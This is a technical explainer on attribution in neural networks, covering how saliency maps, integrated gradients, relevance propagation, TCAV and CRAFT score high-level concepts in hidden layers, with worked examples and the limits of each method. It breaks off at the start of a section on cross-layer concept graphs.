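# Using attribution to ask which high-level ideas a neural network relies on

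## Background: moving attribution from pixels to hidden layers

An attribution is a score for how much one part of a neural network's input or internal activity contributed to a chosen output. Researchers at first computed these scores mainly for the pixels given to image classifiers, which are programs that sort photographs into classes such as "Labrador retriever". In 2018 Chris Olah, then at Google Brain, and several colleagues proposed also computing them for the network's middle layers, where some parts seem to respond to things a person can name, such as a dog's floppy ear. Explanations could then refer to ideas instead of pixels, but this added a source of error that pixel maps don't have, because somebody has to decide which activity stands for which idea.

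### Layers, activations and gradients

A photograph enters the classifier as a grid of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The classifier processes these numbers in a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple rule to each sum, often replacing negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score per class. The layers before it are called hidden layers. Each number a hidden layer produces is an activation, and the part of the layer that computes it is a neuron. Training sets the weights, and nobody specifies what any hidden neuron should respond to.

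Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same detectors at every position in the image. Each of these detectors is called a channel. A channel for floppy ears, for example, would have high activations where the photograph shows a floppy ear and low activations elsewhere.

The gradient of the Labrador score with respect to one activation (or one pixel) is how fast the score would rise if that activation rose slightly while the others in its layer stayed the same. Computing gradients takes little compute because a single backward pass through the network yields them for all pixels and activations.

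### What a saliency map shows

The most common display of attribution for images is the saliency map, a heatmap over the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a toy case. Suppose the score for a class c were just a weighted sum of the pixel values:

S_c(I) = w · I + b

Here I is the image written as a list of numbers, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The size of each weight would then give the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is far from a weighted sum, but a weighted sum approximates it for small changes to a particular photograph. The weights of that approximation are the gradient of S_c at that photograph, so they computed the gradient, dropped the signs, and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. Bright pixels in the resulting map mark where a small change to the image would change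 the class score a lot.

These maps contain information about where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues turned them into bounding boxes for the 2013 localisation contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and got an error of 46.4% with five guesses per image. The winner's error was 29.9%, but the winner had trained on object locations, while Simonyan and colleagues' network was trained only on class labels.

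*SmoothGrad* (2017) describes raw gradient maps as noisy and as only roughly matching the regions a person would pick out. Even a smoother map would not show what the network computed from those regions. If the map highlights a dog's ear, the network might have detected the outline, the colour, the fur, or an ear as such. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), makes the same criticism of input attribution in general, which can identify influential regions but does not reveal how the network represents them or what later layers do with them.

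### The 2018 proposal

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) argued that pixels are a poor unit of attribution (the part of the computation that receives a score). A pixel means little apart from its neighbours, its value changes with brightness even when the object in the image stays the same, and its colour is only remotely related to a high-level concept such as "Labrador retriever". They also found the usual heatmap limited because it covers one class at a time and does not deal with the hidden layers.

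A convolutional network runs every detector at every position, so the activations of one hidden layer form a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. Each cell holds the activation of one neuron. A researcher can divide the cube by position (all detectors at one spot), by channel (one detector at all spots), or into single cells.

The neurons are identified only by index numbers, which do not show what each one detects. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in a blog post also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, give "neuron 538 fired a little bit" as an example of a statement that does not help even experts. Their solution was the semantic dictionary, which pairs each neuron with a picture of what activates it and sorts the pairs by how active each neuron is on a given photograph. "Neuron 538 fired" can then be replaced with "the floppy ear detector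 fired". The pictures come from feature visualization, a technique the group had described a few months earlier in *Feature Visualization* (2017), in which an optimisation procedure adjusts an image until it strongly activates the neuron.

They preferred pictures to words because words can fail to capture what a detector responds to, a problem that applies to every later method that names hidden activity in words. GoogLeNet, the classifier in their demonstrations, has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in the droop and length of the ear and in its surroundings. Labelling them all "floppy ear" hides those differences. Other detectors may respond to things that people recognise on sight but have no good word for, or to nothing a person would recognise.

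With the dictionary in place, the question changes. A researcher no longer has to ask whether the colour of a certain pixel mattered for "Labrador retriever", and can ask whether the floppy ear found at that spot mattered. Olah and colleagues computed the answer with a simple rule:

attribution of a neuron = its activation × the gradient of the class score with respect to that activation

For example, if a floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 4 and the Labrador score rises by 0.5 per unit of extra activation, the neuron's attribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2. A neuron that is inactive on this photograph gets an attribution of zero, even if activating it would strongly change the score. The attribution of a whole position or channel is the sum of its neurons' attributions.

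Each way of dividing the cube of activations has a drawback. Scoring each position shows where the support for a class came from, but combines ear, fur and snout at the same spot into one score. Scoring each channel separates the ear from the fur but loses their locations. Scoring every neuron keeps all of this detail but produces tens of thousands of numbers for one photograph. Olah and colleagues responded by regrouping the cube with matrix factorisation. At about the same time, Kim and colleagues scored learned combinations of channels, called concept vectors.

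The rule also works between two hidden layers. In one of the article's interactive figures, clicking on a channel shows the lower channels that contributed most to it and the higher channels it supports. The attribution graphs that researchers now compute for language models extend this attribution between hidden layers.

Olah and colleagues presented all of this as interface design. Attribution, feature visualization and factorization were replaceable components for a designer to combine. They wrote that no attribution method was clearly the right one and that all of them were perhaps somewhat wrong. The choice did not matter for their purposes, because essentially any other method could be used instead, and a better method would make a better interface.

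This is reasonable for a display but less so for a claim about the network. If two methods disagree about the floppy ear, a user needs to know which to believe and cannot work that out from the screen layout. Olah and colleagues call their interfaces speculative, which seems fair. Their demonstrations display a score for the floppy ear, but they do not switch off the floppy-ear detectors to see whether the Labrador score falls. For the position maps, they also altered the gradient. GoogLeNet's pooling steps keep only the largest of several neighbouring activations, which filled the gradients with noise and checkerboard patterns, so Olah and colleagues spread the gradient over all the neighbours and cancelled the patterns out. The resulting maps look cleaner but no longer show the network's exact gradient.

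### The authors' two doubts

Olah and colleagues ended by discussing whether these interfaces can be trusted. One doubt was whether a neuron keeps roughly the same meaning from one photograph to the next, and whether its picture captures that meaning. They had checked this in GoogLeNet by looking at the range of photographs that excite a neuron and by generating varied images for the same neuron. Many neurons had a consistent meaning that their pictures captured, but others were "poly-semantic", responding to a mixture such as cats and cars. GoogLeNet was also a favourable network for the demonstration, because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, for reasons they did not yet know. They argued that a detector can be useful to think about even if it is flawed, and that an interface could display a neuron's several meanings.

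Later work has mostly strengthened this doubt. According to Barez and colleagues, single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, and researchers have largely shifted to studying features, which in practice are often directions in a layer's activity that involve many neurons. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* also casts doubt on the pictures, concluding that they convey less about what causes a unit to activate than researchers had thought. The 2018 scheme does not depend on single neurons, since a semantic dictionary can list directions just as easily, as its authors had noted.

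The other doubt was about attribution itself. When a network's output depends on a combination of features, there may be no fair way to divide the credit among them. For example, a neuron might fire only when an image contains both an ear and a snout. If we start with a blank image and add the ear first, the neuron fires only when we add the snout, so the snout seems to deserve all the credit. If we add the snout first, the ear seems to deserve it. Attribution that depends in this way on the route from the blank image to the full one is called path-dependent.

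Olah and colleagues replied that the problem hardly arises between adjacent layers, because the mapping between them is essentially linear. In a weighted sum, each contribution is the activation times the weight, regardless of order. Their only caveat was that correlated inputs might raise technicalities. They had no such argument for layers further apart, but reported that, in their experience, attribution from high-level features to the output was much more consistent than attribution to the input. They believed that path-dependence did not dominate it.

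The reply about adjacent layers is a good one, but it doesn't fully cover the headline example. Several layers separate GoogLeNet's floppy-ear detectors from the Labrador score, and each applies its nonlinear rule again. Across those layers, a reader has to rely on the authors' experience, and looking at plausible pictures provides only weak evidence. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, also from 2018, showed this for attribution to pixels. It compared the maps for a trained network with those for a network with random weights and a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. A map that explains the network should differ a great deal between these cases, but for some widely used methods the map did not depend on the weights or the training data. An ordinary edge detector, which has no access to the network, produced pictures that looked much like saliency maps.

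### Presence, detectability and reliance

A floppy ear can be present in the photograph without being detectable in the network, where detectable means that a researcher can tell from the hidden activity whether the photograph has one. The network relies on the ear only if the Labrador score depends on it. The 2018 question was about reliance, which is much harder to establish than presence or detectability.

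The standard way to test whether a property is detectable in a layer is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property. But *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found in tests on synthetic data that a probe can extract a property with high accuracy even when the network's task does not require that property.

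Testing whether a network relies on an idea requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the input, the internal activity or the weights, made to see how the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and interventions on a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. This network keeps separate activity for each patch of the image and for one summary position. They copied activity from the run on one image into the run on another and checked whether the count changed. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary position with over 90% accuracy, but copying that activity had no effect until the final layers. The probe read the total poorly from the middle-layer activity of patches containing shapes, yet copying the activity of one such patch could change the answer from 1 to 2. In the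 final layers, the total was easy to read from these patches, but copying their activity had no effect. The study shows that a probe can detect information at a position where the network doesn't rely on it, and can do poorly at a position where the network does. Because it tested one network on 20 pairs of artificial images, it is weak evidence of how often either happens.

The intervention also has to fit the question, and a long dispute about texture shows how easy it is to choose one that doesn't. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) gave ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, an image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The network's top answer was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%. From tests of this kind, they concluded that such networks favour texture over shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias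 in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) then found that a probe could still identify shape from the convolutional layers of AlexNet, an older classifier, with 77.9% accuracy, against 65.6% for texture. Shape information seemed to be detectable in these networks but largely unused.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that a network's preference between conflicting cues doesn't show which cues it relies on in ordinary photographs. They tested this by suppressing one cue at a time in such photographs. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% on the same shuffled images. Some of the network's drop may come from the unnatural edges that shuffling creates. Still, the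 result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network mostly ignores shape, and it makes the AlexNet finding a much less certain example of unused information.

### Removing and adding activity

One common intervention inside a network is ablation, which removes a unit's activity by setting it to zero or to an average value. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this to a classifier of 365 kinds of scene. Among the 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, they found the four whose removal most reduced its accuracy on ski resorts. These channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting all four to zero cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Setting the 20 most important channels to zero cut it to 53.5%, but accuracy over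 all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%, which shows that the damage was specific to ski resorts.

Ablation can also show whether a network uses the information a probe detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. It ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them according to the gradient. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped the model's answer in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing the same number of random features flipped 1%.

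Steering strengthens, weakens or adds activity in a chosen unit or along a chosen direction. Bau and colleagues steered a network that generates pictures of buildings by activating 20 units associated with doors, and doors appeared. Activating the units at the position of a window could produce a door, but activating them in the sky did not. An experiment like this shows what the activity can cause when someone imposes it, but not that the activity played the same role in an unaltered picture.

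Suppose somebody explains a classification by saying that the Labrador score was high because of the floppy ear. We can ask how they formed the explanation: which activity they scored, what rule they used, how they linked the scores across layers and who chose the name "floppy ear". We can also ask what would make the explanation correct, since a score can be calculated exactly and still misdescribe the network. There are now proofs as well as examples of this problem. Finally, we can ask how anyone could check the explanation, whether by building networks in which the right answer is known or by intervening in networks where it is not.

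## How one idea is given a score

An idea usually involves more than the single neuron scored in the floppy-ear example. It may involve one channel at several positions, several channels together, or a direction that runs through a whole layer. The 2018 rule, activation times gradient, covers all of these. For example, we can apply it to three channels in one hidden layer, using the class score before the network converts scores into probabilities as the output.

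| Channel | Activation | Gradient of the class score | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Channel 2 is the most active of the three but counts slightly against the class. The attributions add up to 1.3, which is the dot product of the activations (2, 3, 1) and the gradients (0.6, −0.1, 0.4), found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

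*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that the same calculation gives the attribution of any combination of units. Suppose an idea accounts for half of channel 1's activation and all of channel 3's. Its activity is (1, 0, 1), so its attribution is the dot product of that with the gradients, 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. The rest of the layer's activity, (1, 3, 0), has an attribution of 0.3, so the two parts still add up to 1.3.

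Each attribution also predicts the effect of an ablation. A score of 1.2 for channel 1 means that setting the channel to zero should lower the class score by 1.2, provided the gradient stays at 0.6 as the activation falls from 2 to 0. The gradient is constant in a weighted sum, but it often changes in a deep network.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a very small example of the failure. A network has one unit with activation a, and its output is

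f(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as a goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from then on. At a = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and the attribution is 2 × 0 = 0. But setting the unit to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. The rule gives no credit to the only unit there is.

This is called saturation, and it occurs in ordinary classifiers too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots a network's output for a series of images that blend from an uninformative starting image into the full photograph. The score for the correct class rises early, then levels off and barely changes near the full photograph. The gradient at the photograph therefore gives little information about what raised the score.

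Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, takes the gradient along the whole climb. The user chooses a baseline a′ that stands for absence, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual values a. The attribution of unit i is the distance it travelled times its average gradient on the way:

IG_i = (a_i − a′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(a′ + α(a − a′))/∂a_i dα

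In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1, which matches the effect of removing the unit. The attributions of several units always add up to F(a) − F(a′), the difference between the output at the actual values and at the baseline. The method requires more computation than the basic rule, using between 20 and 300 gradient calls instead of one.

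The attribution depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, the same unit at the same activation gets an attribution of 0, because the output doesn't change between 1 and 2. Both answers are valid, since the first measures the effect of the whole activation and the second measures the effect of only its second half. A black image is a fairly natural baseline for photographs, but a hidden unit has no equally obvious "off" value, and researchers use zero, an average, or the activation on some other input.

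Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method with axioms rather than experiments, because no test they could think of separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network or from the oddness of altered images. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the output also differs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The basic rule violates this axiom in the example above. They also proved that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the straight line always gives equal credit to two features that play identical roles. Methods that average over many paths can satisfy the same axioms but divide the credit differently when features interact.

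### Relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, instead start with the class score and pass it backwards through the network one layer at a time. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies the method to text classifiers, explains that the relevances assigned in each layer must add up to the class score.

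A common rule for sharing out the credit, in the form that *Combining 3D skeleton data and deep convolutional neural network for balance assessment* gives it, is

relevance passed from neuron j to neuron i = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

Here R_j is the relevance neuron j has received, z_ij is what neuron i contributed to neuron j when the network processed the input, and z_j is the sum of all contributions to j. If j has a relevance of 6 and two lower neurons contributed 3 and 1, they receive relevance of 4.5 and 1.5. A hidden unit's attribution is the total relevance it receives from the layer above.

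Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that relevance propagation was designed to get past flat regions, but objected that it can give different attributions for two networks that compute exactly the same function if their internal wiring differs. The objection is serious for pixel scores but weaker for hidden-unit scores, because asking which internal ideas a network used means asking about its wiring. It still applies to the layers above the hidden unit. If two networks compute a Labrador score from a floppy-ear channel by the same function, it would be odd for the channel to matter more in one of them.

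Recent work on language models supports the propagation rules. Researchers can measure the effect of a unit by copying its activity from one run of the model into another, which is called activation patching. This takes a separate run for every unit, so they often estimate the effect by multiplying the difference in activity by the gradient, which is called attribution patching. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replaced the gradient in this estimate with coefficients from relevance propagation. They tested it on a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for the gradient estimates and 0.956 for the new ones. They chose this contrast as their headline, so the usual gain is probably smaller, but the gradient scores for those layers were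 close to worthless. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes.

### Which activity counts as the idea

All of these rules need someone to specify the unit first. Scoring by channel loses the location and gives a reader hundreds of scores per layer, many of them small. Olah and colleagues estimated that a person would need hours to go through the channels that affect the output only slightly.

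Olah and colleagues instead used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of activations as a sum of a few patterns, with no negative amounts. Each pattern is a mix of channels together with the positions where the mix occurs. The user can factorise the activations to find patterns that describe what the network detected, or the attributions to find patterns that describe what caused this output. Olah and colleagues mostly factorised activations, and they computed new patterns for each photograph. A pattern labelled "floppy ear" in one photograph therefore had no counterpart in the next, so the results could not support any statement about Labradors in general.

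*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) made the groups reusable. The method collects all the images that a network assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, cuts them into crops, and records each channel's average activation on each crop in a table. Factorisation then splits this table into two smaller ones, one holding the concepts, each a fixed mix of channels, and the other holding the amount of each concept in each crop. For a new photograph, the concepts stay the same and only the amounts need calculating. For the class "chain saw", the crops with the largest amounts of each concept suggested that the concepts included the engine, the blade, a human head, jeans and a tree trunk.

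Averaging over positions removes information about where a concept appears, so CRAFT computes a separate heatmap to locate it. CRAFT also doesn't allow negative numbers, so a concept can't consist of one channel being active while another is inactive.

If people can't make sense of a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the concept's parts may still be separate. To test this, the researchers showed people five crops, four from one concept and one from another, and asked them to pick the odd one out. Non-experts were right 61% of the time for the original concepts and 67% for the finer ones from the earlier layer. Machine-learning experts went from 70% to 75%, a difference small enough to be chance.

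To score concepts, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, feeds the altered activity through the rest of the network, and repeats this many times. It doesn't use gradients. A concept's score, called its total Sobol index, is the share of the variation in the output that involves that concept, alone or together with other concepts. A concept can get a high score whether it raises or lowers the class score, because the index measures the size of the variation and not its direction.

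Fel, Picard and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people. Participants studied images with the network's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers on new images. The researchers divided these participants' accuracy by that of people who had seen no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanation helped. For a classifier of huskies and wolves with a hidden bias, CRAFT scored 1.53 and the best heatmap method 1.34. For fossil leaves, the scores were 1.15 and 1.13. For two species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87, so people did worse with it than with no explanation, and none of the other methods helped either.

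### Concept vectors and TCAV

In CRAFT the researcher finds out afterwards which ideas the groups resemble. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, lets the researcher begin with the idea. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe the steps for a question such as whether stripes matter to the class "zebra":

1. Collect photographs of striped things (Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 for some concepts) and a set of random photographs.
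2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. This is the concept vector v, scaled to length 1.
5. For each zebra photograph, compute how fast the zebra score h rises as the layer's activity a moves along v.

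The last quantity is the directional derivative

S = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

and the TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Any set of photographs produces some vector, including a random set. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep the concept only if the TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5.

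In the three-channel example from the start of the section, let the vector for stripes be v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). S is the dot product of v with the gradients (0.6, −0.1, 0.4), which is 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68. This calculation doesn't use the activations (2, 3, 1), so a photograph with no stripe activity would also get 0.68 if its gradients were the same. S measures how sensitive the output is to more of the idea. To get the contribution of the stripes that are present, we multiply S by the amount of stripe activity. That amount is the dot product of the activations with v, 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, so the contribution is 0.68 × 2.0 = 1.36.

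Software can make it hard to tell sensitivity from contribution. Captum's documentation page *Concept-based Interpretability* describes a widely available implementation of TCAV that lets the user choose any attribution method for the layer, then takes the dot product of the result with v. By default it uses the plain gradient, which gives the sensitivity of 0.68 for the three channels. A user who chooses activation times gradient instead gets (1.2, −0.3, 0.4) · (0.6, 0, 0.8) = 1.04, which is neither the sensitivity nor the contribution of 1.36.

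Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, including Kim, point out in *Best of both worlds* (2021) that a large directional derivative may accompany a rise in the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. They also found that TCAV can mark an irrelevant idea as significant. They trained a small network to tell horizontal from vertical bars in images where the bars were randomly red or green, so colour was of no use for the task. The network got every test image right, but colour was detectable in its activations, and TCAV rated colour significant in two of its three layers.

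Counting signs makes this worse. The TCAV score for an irrelevant concept should be near 0.5, but Schrouff and colleagues found that it tended to be 0 or 1, and flipped between the two when they retrained the vector. This can happen at the last hidden layer, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations. The gradient consists of those weights, so S has the same value for every photograph. The fraction of photographs with a positive S can then only be 0 or 1, however small S is.

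Their remedy combines TCAV with integrated gradients. It multiplies the distance the activity has moved from a baseline in the direction of v by the average directional derivative along the way. In the bar network, this score was close to zero for colour and large for orientation. One of their baselines is the photograph's own activity with some of the concept subtracted. With this baseline, the score is the output with the concept minus the output without it, which makes the attribution a small ablation experiment.

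The two scores can lead to different conclusions about a real classifier. For the class "basketball", TCAV gave 0.91 for a concept vector meant to capture perceived race and 0.85 for one meant to capture perceived gender. The integrated scores for both were indistinguishable from scores for vectors trained on shuffled labels, while the integrated scores for the ball and the hoop were high. Schrouff and colleagues add that this doesn't prove the classifier is unbiased. Both kinds of score also depend on the vector, which may capture something that only appears alongside the idea in the example photographs.

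### Attribution in concept space

By 2023 there were many ways to find concepts and several ways to score them, usually sold as package deals. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, separated the two steps. The first step approximates the activity a of a layer as a sum of concept vectors:

a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_k v_k

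where u₁ to u_k are the amounts of each concept. Methods differ in what they allow. K-means clustering permits one concept per crop, so it can't represent an image that combines several. Principal component analysis looks for directions in which the images differ most, so it can miss a dog's head in a set where every image has one. Non-negative factorisation allows several concepts but no negative amounts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild the activity from only a few active concepts at a time, chosen from a list that can be very long. Researchers usually call its concepts features, and the transcoder features behind attribution graphs are close relatives.

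The second step treats the amounts as if they were the network's input. It feeds the sum of concept vectors into the remaining layers and measures how the output depends on each u_i. Any attribution method for pixels can then be applied to concepts. TCAV corresponds to using the plain gradient with respect to u_i, and multiplying that gradient by u_i gives activation times gradient. Fel and colleagues derived seven new concept scores this way, including ones from integrated gradients and occlusion (removing one concept at a time).

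The two steps separate whether an idea can be detected in the network from whether the network relies on it. For example, "grass" may account for much of the network's activity on photographs of St Bernards even if the classifier would recognise the dogs without it.

To compare scores, Fel and colleagues removed concepts from the most to the least important and tracked how quickly the class score fell, and they also added concepts back one by one. For the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, they proved which methods do best. Each class score there is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, with weights w, so

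class score = u₁(v₁ · w) + u₂(v₂ · w) + … + constant

Each concept adds its own term to the score, independently of the others. The score falls fastest if we remove the largest term first, so any method that ranks concepts by the size of their terms is optimal. Activation times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE (a method based on random masks) all rank concepts this way. The plain gradient does not in general, because it gives v_i · w and leaves out the amount of the concept. For example, if one concept has a gradient of 2 and an amount of 0.1, and another has a gradient of 0.5 and an amount of 4, the plain gradient ranks the first higher, although its term is 0.2 and the second concept's term is 2.

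The theorem is correct, but it covers an easy case. Nonlinearity makes it difficult to choose among attribution methods for deep networks, and there is none above the penultimate layer. In ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues found that concept scores performed worse at earlier layers, where no such guarantee exists and where many simpler ideas are found.

The proof also holds for any set of concept vectors, good or bad, because it concerns the network's response to the reconstructed activity, which can differ substantially from the original. For ResNet-50's penultimate layer, non-negative factorisation gave a relative error of 0.57, where 0 would be a perfect copy. Principal component analysis, which is designed to minimise this error, still gave 0.54. A concept score can therefore rank the parts of the reconstruction perfectly but omit how the network uses the activity that the reconstruction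 leaves out.

### Ideas that matter because they are absent

The scores described so far give credit only to ideas that are present, but a classifier might label a photograph as an Irish setter partly because it detects no spaniel. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) says that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation. A network can do this by giving the neuron a negative weight from a spaniel detector and positive input from another source, such as a detector for the setter's coat.

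Ordinary attribution misses the effect because it multiplies the spaniel detector's activation by a gradient. In a photograph of a setter that activation is 0, so the product is 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero misses the effect too, but a baseline that contains the concept would capture it. If the spaniel detector has an activation of 3 at the baseline and 0 in the photograph, and the gradient is −0.5 throughout, its attribution is (0 − 3) × (−0.5) = 1.5 in favour of "setter".

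Hesse and colleagues compute the attribution for "setter" on photographs of other classes, where the spaniel features do occur and can receive negative scores. They call this non-target attribution. They also look for the image patches that produce a neuron's lowest activation, rather than only those that produce its highest, as is usual.

They then tested whether such patches suppress activity in ordinary classifiers. For each channel in the last layer before the classification step, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner. In VGG19, an older convolutional classifier, the mean activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with one of the least activating patches. In ResNet-50 the figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. Random patches lowered the activation much less in both networks, so covering a corner of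 the image can't explain most of the drop. The effect was much weaker in a vision transformer, where the activation went from −0.14 without a patch to −0.18 with a random patch and −0.24 with a least activating one.

These numbers show that suppression is common in the two convolutional networks, but not whether the suppressing patches depict ideas a person could name. Hesse and colleagues judge this by looking at the patches. They report that channels that respond to one dog breed often seem to be suppressed by features of a similar breed, such as a Leonberger's features for a channel that responds to Border collies.

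Their last experiment shows what can go wrong when a developer considers only ideas that are present. They trained three versions of a network to classify skin lesions, using images in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. The first version had no correction. The second had a training penalty on any attribution of the "benign" score to the patch. The third also had a penalty on attribution of the "malignant" score to the patch in benign images.

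| Training | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches on malignant images only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty for presence | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty for presence and absence | 81% | 59% |

On images without patches, the third version got 81%, the same as a network trained on unbiased data. Most of the improvement is real, but the last column suggests that a good deal of the bias remains, though Hesse and colleagues conclude that their strategy removed it. The third version recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and only 43% of those with one. The extra attribution maps roughly doubled the computation needed for training, and that computation grows with the number of classes. A negative non-target score can also be noise, so the researchers recommend it as a complement to the search for suppressing patches.

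### From single photographs to a whole class

Most of the scores above are for a single input. A claim such as "this network relies on stripes to recognise zebras" is about many inputs, so their scores have to be combined somehow. Suppose a concept gets scores of 3, −1, −1 and −1 on four photographs. The mean is 0, which suggests that the concept doesn't matter. TCAV uses the fraction of scores that are positive, which is 25%, so by its measure the concept mostly works against the class. Captum also offers a magnitude score, the sum of the positive scores divided by the sum of the absolute values of all scores, which is 3/6, or 50%, here. You can't tell from any of these three numbers that the concept strongly supported the class in one photograph and mildly opposed it in the others.

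In the bar network of Schrouff and colleagues, the orientation concept's score for the output "vertical" was about +50 percentage points on images of vertical bars and about −50 on images of horizontal ones. Over an even mixture of the two, the mean would be close to zero, as it is for colour, even though the network depends entirely on orientation and not at all on colour. Averaging within each class shows the difference between the two concepts. Opposite effects within a class would still cancel, as would the effects of an idea that helps in one context and hurts in another.

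The score also depends on which photographs go into the average. TCAV uses the photographs that carry the class label, and CRAFT uses those the network assigns to the class. Only CRAFT's selection includes the oranges that the network mistakes for lemons, which may be the photographs a developer needs to see.

Fel and colleagues record the top-scoring concept for each image instead of relying on a single average. A concept's prevalence depends on how often it scores highest, and its reliability is the network's accuracy on those images. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the top concept in 90% of images. A concept that looked like a pile of round yellow objects scored highest in far fewer images, and the network classified only 40% of those correctly. A class average would have given the pile concept a low score without showing that the network tends to fail when it relies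 on that concept. They also linked one of the errors, an orange classified as a lemon, to the peel texture that the two fruits share.

Schrouff and colleagues tested whether concept scores for single images help people more than scores for a whole class. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a classifier would label each of 40 images a zebra. Participants without explanations were right 69% of the time, and those who saw only class-level scores were right 65% of the time. Those who also saw the scores for each image were right 82% of the time. The task favours image-level scores, since participants judged one image at a time and many of the images were unusual, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey.

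## How scores are linked across layers

A score for the floppy ear measures how much it contributed to "Labrador retriever", but doesn't show how the network detected the ear or what the later layers did with it. To find out, researchers compute attributions between hidden layers. They treat a unit in one layer as the output and score units in earlier layers by how much they contributed to it. Repeating this gives a graph whose nodes are units and whose edges are the attributions between them.

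### Concept graphs for image classifiers

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) builds such graphs using relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the layers. An ordinary heatmap adds up the relevance that reaches each pixel by every route. Concept Relevance Propagation blocks all routes except those through a channel the user selects, so the heatmap shows only that channel's share. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mostly highlighted the head. The single-channel heatmaps placed a "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel at the head and two "dots" channels on the body. Adding up the relevance in each heatmap showed that the dotted texture mattered most.

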